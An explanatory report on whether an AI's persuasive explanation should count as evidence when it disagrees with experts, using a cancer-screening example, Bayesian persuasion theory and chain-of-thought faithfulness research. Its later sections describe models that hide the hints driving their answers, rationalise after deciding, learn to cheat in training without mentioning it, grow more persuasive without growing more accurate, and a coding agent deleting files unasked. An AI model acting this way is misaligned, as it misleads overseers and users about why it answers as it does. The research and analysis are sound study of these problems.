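# Persuasive explanations as evidence when an AI disagrees with experts

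## An AI disagrees with the experts and gives its reasons

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Doctors, lawyers, officials and members of the public ask them for judgements as well as facts, and the models usually give reasons for their judgements. Specialists would often agree with these judgements, but sometimes a model argues well for a *divergent conclusion*, an answer that conflicts with what most qualified experts on the question believe. In this report, an *explanation* is any text that an AI offers as the reasons for its answer, whenever and however the AI produced it. How far should an explanation count as evidence that the divergent conclusion is right? Computer scientists approach this question by asking whether explanations match what happened inside the system, while philosophers ask when a person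 should defer to an authority at all.

In an invented example with invented figures, a panel of cancer specialists supports a screening programme and an AI system advises ending it. The AI's short rationale is that for every 1,000 people screened, the programme prevents 2 deaths and leads to the overtreatment of 12 people, and that the harm outweighs the benefit. Overtreatment here means surgery, radiation or drugs for a cancer that would never have troubled the patient.

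People have had much the same dispute without an AI involved. In 2014 the Swiss Medical Board advised phasing out mammography programmes, and Biller-Andorno and Jüni, who had both served on its expert panel, defended the advice by arguing that a public health programme should clearly do more good than harm. The American College of Radiology and the Society of Breast Imaging condemned their article and the journal that printed it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Swiss Medical Board*. The critics knew who had written the article. The ASCO Post's *Swiss Medical Board Members Discuss Recommendation to Phase Out Mammography Screening* lists the pair's posts, in biomedical ethics at Zurich and in social and preventive medicine at Bern. Anyone could write to them and ask how they had arrived at their view, whereas a panel that asks an AI the same question gets more text from the AI.

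### Why disagreement is the hard case

When the AI and the experts agree, the quality of the explanation has little effect on the decision. If the AI had advised the panel to keep the programme, the specialists would have kept it anyway, whether the AI's rationale was brilliant or muddled.

When they disagree, one tempting policy is to go by track record. If a system has been right more often than its users, then on the view that philosophers call preemptionism its verdict should replace the users' own reasons, since mixing in a weaker judgement only lowers accuracy. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this. On Lange's account an AI's output is one reason among others. It is a strong one by default, but users should withhold or revisit their deference in any of four situations:

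- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

An AI conclusion that differs from the experts' meets the third condition almost by definition, though someone could argue that the AI has become so much better than the experts that they no longer count as comparably reliable. So the default stops applying in exactly the cases where following it would change what the expert does. Since the panel already knows its own field and the AI's bare verdict is only a yes or no, the panel's main new information is often the AI's explanation.

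Whether the AI's explanation is evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the explanation is if the AI's claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the AI would produce an equally impressive case for ending the programme 90% of the time if ending it were right, and 90% of the time if ending it were wrong. The ratio is then 1, and the panel should not change its view, however impressive it finds the text. If the second figure were 30%, the ratio would be 3, and the text would deserve some weight.

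### What an explanation can be, and what users see

A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Developers have models write one because it improves the answers. A model can also condense a trace into a summary. A *post-hoc rationale* justifies an answer that is already settled, and a model other than the one that found the answer can write it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used all three kinds of explanation for the same set of exam problems. DeepSeek R1, which exposes its full trace, supplied the traces and the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarised the traces. A third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc rationales. It had played no part in producing R1's answers, so it could at best guess how R1 had reached them.

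Users of the leading commercial models rarely see a trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, the visible text is a summary written by a different model. No setting returns the raw trace, and the newer models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also hides raw traces and gives summaries only to developers who request them, as does Google for its Gemini 3 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. These rules apply to developers who build on the models. The chat apps may differ in detail, but Palod and colleagues report that ordinary users get summaries too.

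The cancer panel would therefore most likely have the reasons in the AI's answer, and perhaps a summary of a trace. A model has usually finished its trace and reached its conclusion by the time it writes those reasons, so much of what people read as explanation is probably post-hoc rationale. The trace can be post-hoc too, since a model may have its answer before it starts writing the trace. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that are a working part of the model's computation from traces that mainly rationalise the answer afterwards.

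Even when a model's reasoning trace helps produce its answer, the trace may not work as an explanation. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out that training shapes the final answer for a reader, whereas the trace only has to help produce that answer. They compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold what the person needs to continue after the next reset, but it doesn't have to show the calculations in between or use words in their usual sense, so an observer who reads it as plain English may misread it.

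Their arithmetical version uses the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that calculates each term from the earlier ones needs the first five to calculate 42. Yet few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, and nobody could be sure from the list alone how the program calculated it.

### Persuasive, sound and faithful

An explanation is *persuasive* if it makes readers more likely to accept the answer, whether or not the answer is right. It is *sound* if its premises are true and support its conclusion. It is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the model's answer.

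How persuasive an explanation is depends on its audience. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnosis in technical language that convinces a lay reader while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. The paper uses the term "plausible", which covers both how convincing an explanation appears and how closely it resembles human reasoning. Soundness depends on the argument and the world, regardless of who is reading. A sound argument supports its conclusion but need not prove it, so a sound argument from good trials can still reach a false conclusion, and an unsound one can reach a true one by luck. Faithfulness depends on the model and is the hardest of the three to establish. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) acknowledges, nobody can directly observe the process that produced an answer,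 so researchers have to rely on indirect tests.

The three properties don't always occur together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people who graded them, but their answers were correct no more often than before. Levy and colleagues note that a trace can present a valid path to the solution that the model didn't take. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a model can also get the answer wrong and faithfully report the reasoning that led it there. Each made-up case below illustrates one of the combinations that an expert has most reason to keep in mind.

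| Persuasive | Sound | Faithful | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A model adds up the deaths in a trial correctly and shows the sum it used. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A model recalls the answer to a famous problem from its training text, then writes a correct proof that had no part in the recall. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A model concludes that a drug will work in people because it worked in mice, and gives that as its reason in confident prose. |
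| Yes | No | No | A user hints at a favourite answer; the model follows the hint and cites a study that does not exist. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A model sets out the correct derivation it used, in notation its readers cannot follow. |
| No | No | Yes | A model reports that it chose option B because the last three answers were B. |

A model's reasoning trace can be valid without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the trace gives a correct proof that the model never used, a mathematician can still accept the result because of the proof. A faithful trace can also contain a poor argument, such as an inference from results in mice, and an expert who reads it can see exactly where the model went wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers test traces for both validity and faithfulness.

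### The expert's two questions

When an AI disagrees with an expert, the expert wants to know whether the AI's conclusion is right and why the AI reached it, in particular whether it made a mistake or has different values. The soundness of the AI's explanation bears on the first question, and its faithfulness bears on the second.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people evaluate explanations as arguments rather than as accounts of what the model did. This is sensible advice for someone checking whether the conclusion is right. They also maintain that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong when the reader can check every premise of the argument. For example, the proof in the table is safe to use regardless of what produced it. Their warning has more force when the reader must take some premises on trust, because what led the model to assert them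 then matters a lot.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, meaning a clash of desires, preferences or aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives one of his examples, in which an onlooker watches a chess expert open weakly against a novice. The onlooker can't tell from the move alone whether the expert wrongly believes it is strong or wants to give the novice a chance. In another case from the entry, two researchers agree about which treatments would cure which diseases, but there is only enough money for one disease and they want to cure different ones, so more data about the treatments would not resolve their disagreement.

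A model may disagree with experts because it has a fact wrong or reasons badly, or because it weighs outcomes differently. Weighing outcomes differently overlaps with what safety researchers call misalignment but is not the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. An AI could weigh the harms of overtreatment exactly as its developers intended and still disagree with a panel of oncologists.

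The AI's answer may also have no stable cause, such as a false belief or a hidden aim. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes models that fail consistently from incoherent models, whose outcomes vary between attempts. If, given the same evidence, the AI on Monday recommends ending the programme and on Tuesday recommends keeping it, the panel need not search for hidden values. But consistent answers wouldn't reveal whether the cause is a fixed false belief or a fixed aim, since either could produce them.

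It is hard to tell whether an AI has made a mistake or has different aims, even when people can see what it did. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, describes a coding agent that deletes files without being asked. The agent may have been pursuing its own objective, or it may have misread or lost track of its instructions, and the study calls the boundary between these "inherently blurred". It predicts that mistakes will become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models grow more capable.

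Some philosophers hold that moral convictions are beliefs, and others hold that they are attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes both positions. If moral convictions are beliefs, then when Jane thinks eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, one of them is mistaken in the same way as someone who is wrong about the age of the Earth. On this view, a model can both have different values and have made a mistake.

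### Ground truth

Some disagreements between an AI and experts can be settled by *ground truth*, an independent fact or test that shows whether an answer is right, such as the answer key to an exam or a computer check of a proof. When ground truth exists, experts can check the AI's answer directly, so its explanation may be helpful but they don't need it to decide who is right.

Ground truth also lets researchers measure how well people handle AI advice. *Over-reliance* is following the advice when it is wrong. *Discrimination* is a reader's ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Someone who accepts nine out of ten right answers and nine out of ten wrong ones has no discrimination, while someone who accepts seven out of ten right answers and three out of ten wrong ones has a good deal, even though they accept fewer answers overall. Palod and colleagues could score their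 readers this way because their problems came from an engineering entrance exam with known answers.

In policy, ground truth tends to come late and incomplete. The Canadian National Breast Screening Study needed 25 years of follow-up to estimate that overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer the patient would otherwise never have noticed, could account for 21.9% of the cancers that screening found, a figure cited by the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm. That figure is still an estimate for a group, because once doctors have treated a patient, nobody can find out what that person's cancer would have done if left alone. Ending a screening programme would not settle the question any faster. The radiologists who attacked the Swiss advice warned that its "disastrous results may take years to develop". Any such deaths would come long after the decision, so it would take about as long to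 show that the radiologists were wrong as to show that they were right.

Ethical questions may have no ground truth that could eventually settle them. A trial can count averted deaths and overtreated patients, but it can't measure how many overtreated patients are justified to avert one death. Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution. Philosophers who think there are moral facts will disagree, but they can't measure those facts either.

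Strategy poses a different problem because decisions mostly happen once and against opponents who respond. A government that decides against a blockade never learns what the blockade would have achieved. If it goes ahead and things turn out badly, the plan may have been foolish, or it may have been the best one available but unlucky. One outcome is very little to judge by, and historians can argue over it for decades.

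The shortage of ground truth also undermines the AI's track record, which might otherwise compensate for a doubtful explanation. Developers can count how many exam problems a model solves, but nobody has a comparable count of how often a model is right to recommend that a health service close a screening programme. A record from exam problems does not meet Lange's condition about validated domains.

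## How far a good argument should move an expert

With no track record for questions like the screening programme, the panel has to decide how much the AI's explanation should shift its opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the expert's odds before reading the explanation, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterwards. The prior odds should already account for the AI's disagreement. Otherwise the expert counts the AI's verdict twice, once by itself and once as the conclusion of its argument.

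The evidence is that the explanation convinced the expert, so the likelihood ratio compares how often that would happen if the AI were right with how often it would happen if the AI were wrong. People easily forget the second rate, because someone who has just been convinced rarely thinks about the false claims that might have convinced them equally well. An expert who disagrees with the AI usually has to guess both rates.

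Suppose a specialist on the cancer panel gives the AI a 20% chance of being right about ending the programme. A single draft of the AI's argument would convince her with probability 0.4 if the AI is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If the draft convinces her, the likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 and her belief rises to 50%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, and her belief falls to about 14%.

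### The best of twenty drafts

Suppose the AI instead writes 20 independent drafts and shows the expert only the one most likely to convince her. It fails only if all 20 drafts would have failed. If the AI is right, each draft has a 0.6 chance of failing, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 0.00004, and she is almost certain to be convinced. If the AI is wrong, each draft has a 0.9 chance of failing, so the chance that all 20 fail is about 0.12, and she is convinced with probability 0.88. The ratio of the two probabilities of convincing her is about 1.14, so her belief that the AI is right should rise only to about 22%, even though the same text could have justified 50% if it had been the only draft.

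| Drafts to choose from | Convinced if AI is right | Convinced if AI is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief if convinced | Belief if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 50% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 2.3 | 36% | 3% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 22% | below 0.01% |

The last column shows what happens when the AI fails to convince her. If it had 20 drafts to choose from, failure is about 3,300 times more likely when its answer is wrong than when it is right, so she can almost rule out its answer. Her average belief after reading must equal her belief before, so this large drop has to balance the gains from being convinced. She expects to be convinced about 90% of the time, so she learns little when it happens.

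This applies even if the AI doesn't write 20 drafts on the spot, because training that rewards text people approve of does some of the selecting in advance. That may be what happened in the experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where feedback made AI systems more persuasive but no more accurate. A panel member might also select, by regenerating the answer until a good one appears or by forwarding only the most impressive of several.

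The calculation assumes that the AI would argue for ending the programme whether or not that was right, that it can tell which draft will convince this particular reader, and that the drafts are independent of one another, given whether ending the programme is right. Some of these assumptions are generous to the AI. In practice, 20 drafts from one model probably repeat much of the same argument. If all 20 were copies, choosing among them would make no difference and the ratio would stay at 4.

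The fourth assumption is that the specialist is either convinced or not, with the same bar as before. If she can grade arguments finely and knows about the 20 drafts, she can raise the bar, and selection may then help her. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compare the highest results from a large sample with an equal number of results chosen at random. They prove that selection always benefits the decision maker under some distributions, including experiments with normally distributed noise, and always harms them under others.

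The specialist's numbers fit the favourable case if the quality of drafts follows a bell curve and being right shifts the curve up by about one standard deviation. She could then raise her bar until the best of 20 drafts for a wrong answer convinces her only 10% of the time. The best of 20 for a right answer would still convince her about 73% of the time. That ratio of 7.3 would raise her belief to about 65%, higher than a single draft would.

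This result probably doesn't help many readers of AI prose. The specialist would have to tell an argument in the top 0.5 per cent from one in the top 10 per cent, and fluent, well-organised text may make the two hard to distinguish. She would also have to know how much selection took place, because the result is about selection that the evaluator anticipates, as Di Tillio and colleagues specify in a 2018 version of the paper.

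If she doesn't know whether the AI selected the explanation from several drafts, she should average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks a lone draft and the best of 20 are equally likely. Her chance of being convinced is then 0.70 if the AI is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, which gives a ratio of 1.43 and a belief of 26%. That is much closer to the 22% for the best of 20 than to the 50% for a lone draft, because selected explanations are much more likely to convince her. Being convinced should therefore raise her estimate that selection took place from 50% to about 85%.

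She also loses the strong evidence against an answer that a failed explanation would otherwise give her. If the explanation fails, her belief falls only to 13%, because the most likely reason is that the AI offered the only draft it wrote. If she mistakes the best of 20 drafts for a single draft, she will move to 50% for nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers she reads.

### Facts that an interested party selects

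Selection also happens inside an argument, through what its author leaves out. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. By law, the arguer can leave facts out but can't say anything false. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Each such fact is real evidence, but with enough facts to choose from, the arguer could apparently make the buyer believe anything.

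Yudkowsky's solution is for the buyer to take into account how the speaker chose what to report. He illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If they would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If they report every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. If they had decided to report those flips only when more than 98% sure that the coin favours heads, the same report implies odds of better than 49 to 1 that it does.

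Yudkowsky's companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, contrasts the clever arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes before writing down a probability. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that this goes too far, because a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case for many false claims, so a convincing case is still some evidence. The best-of-20 calculation supports this, with a ratio slightly above 1. But the reply gets weaker as the arguer's resources grow, and with 50 drafts the ratio would be about 1.005.

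An AI may argue for a conclusion or try to find the right one, depending on what someone asked it to do. A panel member who types "why should we end this programme?" is in effect asking for a case against the programme. One who gives the model the trial data and asks what the panel should do is more likely to get an attempt to find the right answer, though training may still have pushed the model towards answers that please readers. Colleagues who later see only the answer can't tell which prompt produced it.

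Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. Someone who objects to an argument usually already knows the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to infer that the arguer is hiding more of them. This applies most to experts. If the AI cites a trial that a specialist had overlooked, the trial is still evidence, and she already knows most of what the AI might have left out. She loses this advantage when the argument moves outside her field, say from oncology to a model of health-service costs, because she is then hearing only one side of a subject that is new to her.

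Economists have found conditions under which a reader can see through selective reporting completely. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but can't misreport it. Milgrom proves that the buyer still learns everything relevant to the purchase. The salesman can always show all the data, so he will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer at least as impressed. But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's motives won't, on average, be more impressed than the full data would justify. So the report must leave the buyer exactly as impressed as the full data would. In practice, the buyer treats every gap as bad news, so the salesman does best to show all the data.

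As Milgrom acknowledges, the result depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests modelling concealment by making the number of data points random and unverifiable, but he doesn't explore that case, which is the one most like reading an AI's answer. He does analyse a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This is close to the best-of-20 case, and the buyer can correct for the selection because he knows the total number of data points.

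Escudé (2023) relaxes some of these assumptions in a model where the sender gathers information covertly and has a limited ability to misreport it. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and still learns everything the sender discovered. This is encouraging for readers of AI explanations, but the result describes an equilibrium, in which each side has already worked out how the other behaves. It also wouldn't cover an AI that can invent a study without anyone noticing.

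Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model provide verifiable information, so they can withhold facts but can't make them up. A strategically sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition. Competition generally isn't enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed one, although it helps more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's paper on competing persuaders gives a condition under which the full truth comes out in this kind of setting: whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.

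The specialist meets some of these requirements. She knows the relevant variables, so she can notice when an important trial is missing. But she doesn't know the AI's preferences, or whether it really has any. She could at least find out who pays a lobbyist. *Strategic Argumentation* models an expert whose preferences the decision maker doesn't know, to explain why biased experts volunteer facts against their own case. So when the AI concedes that screening prevents 2 deaths per 1,000 people, that doesn't prove it is even-handed.

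Real readers are less sceptical than the theory requires. In the laboratory experiments in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information, so senders did not always disclose it. When the experimenters revealed the withheld information after each round, behaviour slowly converged on full disclosure. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which a player acting as a researcher could manipulate a sample to win an evaluator's approval. Researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but evaluators departed from it significantly, and researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. Experts in policy and strategy mostly lack the feedback that helped the receivers in the first experiments.

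### A limit on how often a rational reader changes course

A persuader can gain even from a reader who makes no mistakes and knows what the persuader is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if his estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which tests to order and whom to subpoena. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full result.

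If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones. An incriminating result then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which turns prior odds of 3 to 7 into even odds, just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty, and each conviction is right given what she has seen. When she acquits, she is certain that the defendant is innocent, because this investigation never clears a guilty person. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the persuader's best strategy, whenever the receiver takes the action the persuader likes least, she is certain that it is the right one. A failed attempt at persuasion is therefore conclusive evidence here, as it nearly was with 20 drafts.

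The most important assumption is commitment, meaning that the prosecutor can't hide or distort a result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that they can relax this assumption and let him conceal results, provided that what he reveals is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. They compare this to clinical trials, where researchers must register the design before enrolling patients if they want a major journal to consider the results. Users of AI rarely have an equivalent to registration. A panel could imitate it by fixing the question and the number of runs in advance and then reading every answer.

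Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader without this power of commitment can't gain more than one who has it, so their model gives an upper limit. Suppose a specialist on the cancer panel starts at 20% and changes her recommendation only at 50% or above. Her belief after hearing the AI must still average 20%, so the AI can bring her to 50% at most 40% of the time. An AI with 20 drafts would get her there 90% of the time if she treated each argument as its only draft. A panel that is won over in most of its disagreements with an AI should therefore conclude either that 20% was too low or that wrong answers convince it more often than it realised.

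### Arguments and testimony

All of this treats an explanation as a kind of testimony, whose weight depends on who offers it and why. A serious objection is that someone who makes an argument, unlike a witness, gives readers the reasons themselves, which they can assess without trusting the author. If the premises are true and the steps are valid, the conclusion is true, even if the author was a liar, took a bribe or threw away 19 other drafts. The proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers would be just as good if a fraudster had written it.

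On this view, the specialist in the example ignores most of her evidence. She updates on the fact that the argument convinced her when she could update on what it says. Once she knows that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows from them, the number of drafts gives her no further evidence. Looking at motives is also risky, because a reader who can discount any argument because of its origin never has to concede one. The same habit would discount experts' arguments too. Radiologists who defend mammography have an interest in it, since reading mammograms is part of their work, but the panel would be foolish to ignore their reasons because of that.

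The objection is correct about sound arguments, but the specialist never directly observes that an argument is sound. She observes only that she looked for a flaw and didn't find one, which also happens when she misses a flaw. The 0.1 in the example can stand for this miss rate. If she catches 90% of faulty arguments, an AI that searches 20 different faulty arguments for one that persuades her has a good chance of finding one.

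Few arguments in medicine or policy are valid in the logician's sense, where true premises guarantee the conclusion. Most only make the conclusion more likely, and a further fact can undo that support. The AI's figures of 2 deaths prevented and 12 people overtreated could be correct for one trial while four other trials found something different. The specialist could confirm that every sentence is true and still be misled, so how the AI chose its facts matters too.

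*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander 2019) argues that people who can't trust their own checking of an argument should not let it change their minds. A friend had complained to Alexander that many people lack the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they are given a valid argument for it. Alexander at first agreed, then decided that having this skill would be a terrible idea. If someone made him a strong case that historians have the early Bronze Age all wrong, he would agree that it sounded sensible and keep his old opinion. He calls this the correct Bayesian response because, if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, "argument convincingness provides no evidence", which means his likelihood ratio is 1 and he should keep his prior.

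This is a good policy for an outsider to ancient history. It suits an expert in her own field less well, because expertise should include being able to tell good arguments from bad ones better than chance. Still, heavy selection can push even a capable reader most of the way to Alexander's position, as the drop from 4 to 1.14 shows.

The policy also has the drawback that a reader who follows it will never learn from an argument that the consensus is wrong, and this drawback grows as AI systems improve. But better AI should mainly raise the reader's prior probability that the AI is right. If the specialist had grounds to give the AI a 60% chance of being right, its best-of-20 argument would raise that only to 63%, and nearly all of her confidence would come from the AI's reliability.

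Distrust is no longer justified when the reader can verify each step. Suppose that such a check passes one faulty argument in a million, and that a right answer nearly always comes with an argument that passes. With 20 drafts to choose from, a wrong answer gets through about 20 times in a million. The likelihood ratio is then around 50,000, which should raise a belief of 20% to above 99.99%. Even with 10,000 drafts, the ratio would be about 100 and the belief should rise to 96%. Roughly, selection seriously weakens the evidence once the number of drafts multiplied by the miss rate approaches 1. That takes about ten drafts when the specialist reads unaided and about a million with the step-by-step check. It is a mistake to reject an argument that has passed such a check because of distrust in its author.

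Most explanations that an expert sees combine steps she can check strictly with steps she has to judge. The specialist can recalculate the AI's totals and look up the trials it cites, but she has to judge whether a trial from the 1980s still applies to today's patients. If nine steps pass a strict check and the tenth rests on judgement, her miss rate for the whole argument is roughly her miss rate for the tenth step. An AI choosing among drafts that all pass the strict checks would end up choosing based on that step.

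## Whether the stated reasons are what produced the answer

When an expert can't verify a step in an AI's argument, it helps to know whether that step led the AI to its conclusion or whether the AI added it afterwards. Suppose the AI advised ending the screening programme because of the 12 overtreated patients. The panel can dispute how much overtreatment matters, and a good rebuttal should change the AI's advice. If the advice came from something else, such as the way a panel member worded the question, the panel could refute every sentence about overtreatment and still get the same advice.

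A language model can reach an answer before it writes any reasons. It first runs the whole prompt through many layers of calculation, which turn the words into long lists of numbers called activations. It then writes one word at a time, calculating again before each new word. On an easy question, the activations may already contain the answer before the model writes the first word. In that case, the model will still write out reasons if its prompt or training calls for them, but the answer no longer depends on them.

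Many researchers nonetheless read traces as accounts of how a model decided. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used traces treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medical AI (16 of 42).

### Planted hints

The standard test plants a cause that the researchers know about and then looks for it in the trace:

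1. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that favours another option. In the sample prompt in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. They pick out the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the trace in those cases mentions the hint.

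The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint probably caused the switch. If the trace gives only chemical reasons for A and never mentions the professor, it leaves out that probable cause. Models also change their answers by chance, so researchers check that answers move to the hinted option more often than to the other wrong ones.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that disputes how much such results prove, the paper used sets of similar cases that differed in some biasing feature. The feature affected the models' final answers but didn't appear in their reasoning traces.

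Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the test to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which write a long trace before they answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, reports that these models' faithfulness was as low as 25% for some types of hint, so the hint that had changed the answer was missing from about three traces in four. Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks where cheating could earn a high score. The models learned to cheat, but in most of these tasks the cheating was almost never mentioned in their traces. Training the models to make better use of their traces made the traces a little more faithful, but the benefit soon levelled off.

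Most users see the answer and not the trace, so it matters where a hint is mentioned. Young sorted 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models had chosen the option that a misleading hint favoured. Both the trace and the answer mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the trace did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The models varied widely. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, although 93% of its traces did, while Qwen3.5-27B left the hint out of its answer after mentioning it in its trace just 19.6% of the time.

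These percentages are rough. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", which miss paraphrases. The 10,506 cases include every answer that matched the misleading hint, so some may be mistakes the model would have made anyway. A companion study by Young found that changing how traces are classified can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. Other researchers have found much higher rates for some models. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% with the Stanford professor hint, compared with 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary chat model.

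*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that leaving out the hint is not the same as being unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a list of steps. A trace might report several considerations that mattered and miss one. This is a fair objection to calling the whole trace unfaithful, but it is less useful to the cancer panel, because the missing factor is the one that changed the answer.

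The test is harder to use on newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the clues in its prompts much less often than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. If a model ignores the professor, its answer doesn't switch and the test has nothing to measure. Ignoring hints is good, but it doesn't show that the model's reasons are faithful when something subtler influences it. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes, as its title indicates, that these tests have become useless.

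Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The two answers can't both be right, and a bias towards "yes" explains the pair better than either argument does. Someone who asked only one of the questions would have no reason to suspect this.

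### Finding the answer before the reasons

Hint experiments show only that the trace omits some influence on the answer. To find out when the model reached its answer, researchers train a *probe*. This is a small statistical model that makes predictions from a larger model's activations.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ran paired-hint tests on three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They compared answers with and without the hint to separate cases where the hint changed the answer from cases where the model resisted the hint or would have chosen the hinted option anyway. They kept only reasoning traces that didn't explicitly mention the hint. Then they trained probes on the activations just before the first word of the trace to predict whether the model was about to follow the hint and rationalise.

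Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random case of rationalising above a random case of another kind, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 65% to 82%. On the narrower task of distinguishing answers that the hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it, the probes did about as well as an AI monitor that read the entire trace. Probes that used the activations at the end of the trace did better than the monitor.

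The monitor was GPT-5-nano, a small model, and a stronger one might have found more in the traces. The three models studied are also far smaller than the systems a cancer panel would consult, and a score of 65% is not much better than chance. Still, the reasons can't have produced the signal that the early probes detected, because the model hadn't written any yet.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to recover the option the hint favoured. In one set of tests on Qwen, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the trace, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. They suggest the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its final answer. A person reading the middle of such a trace might well see an honest attempt at the question.

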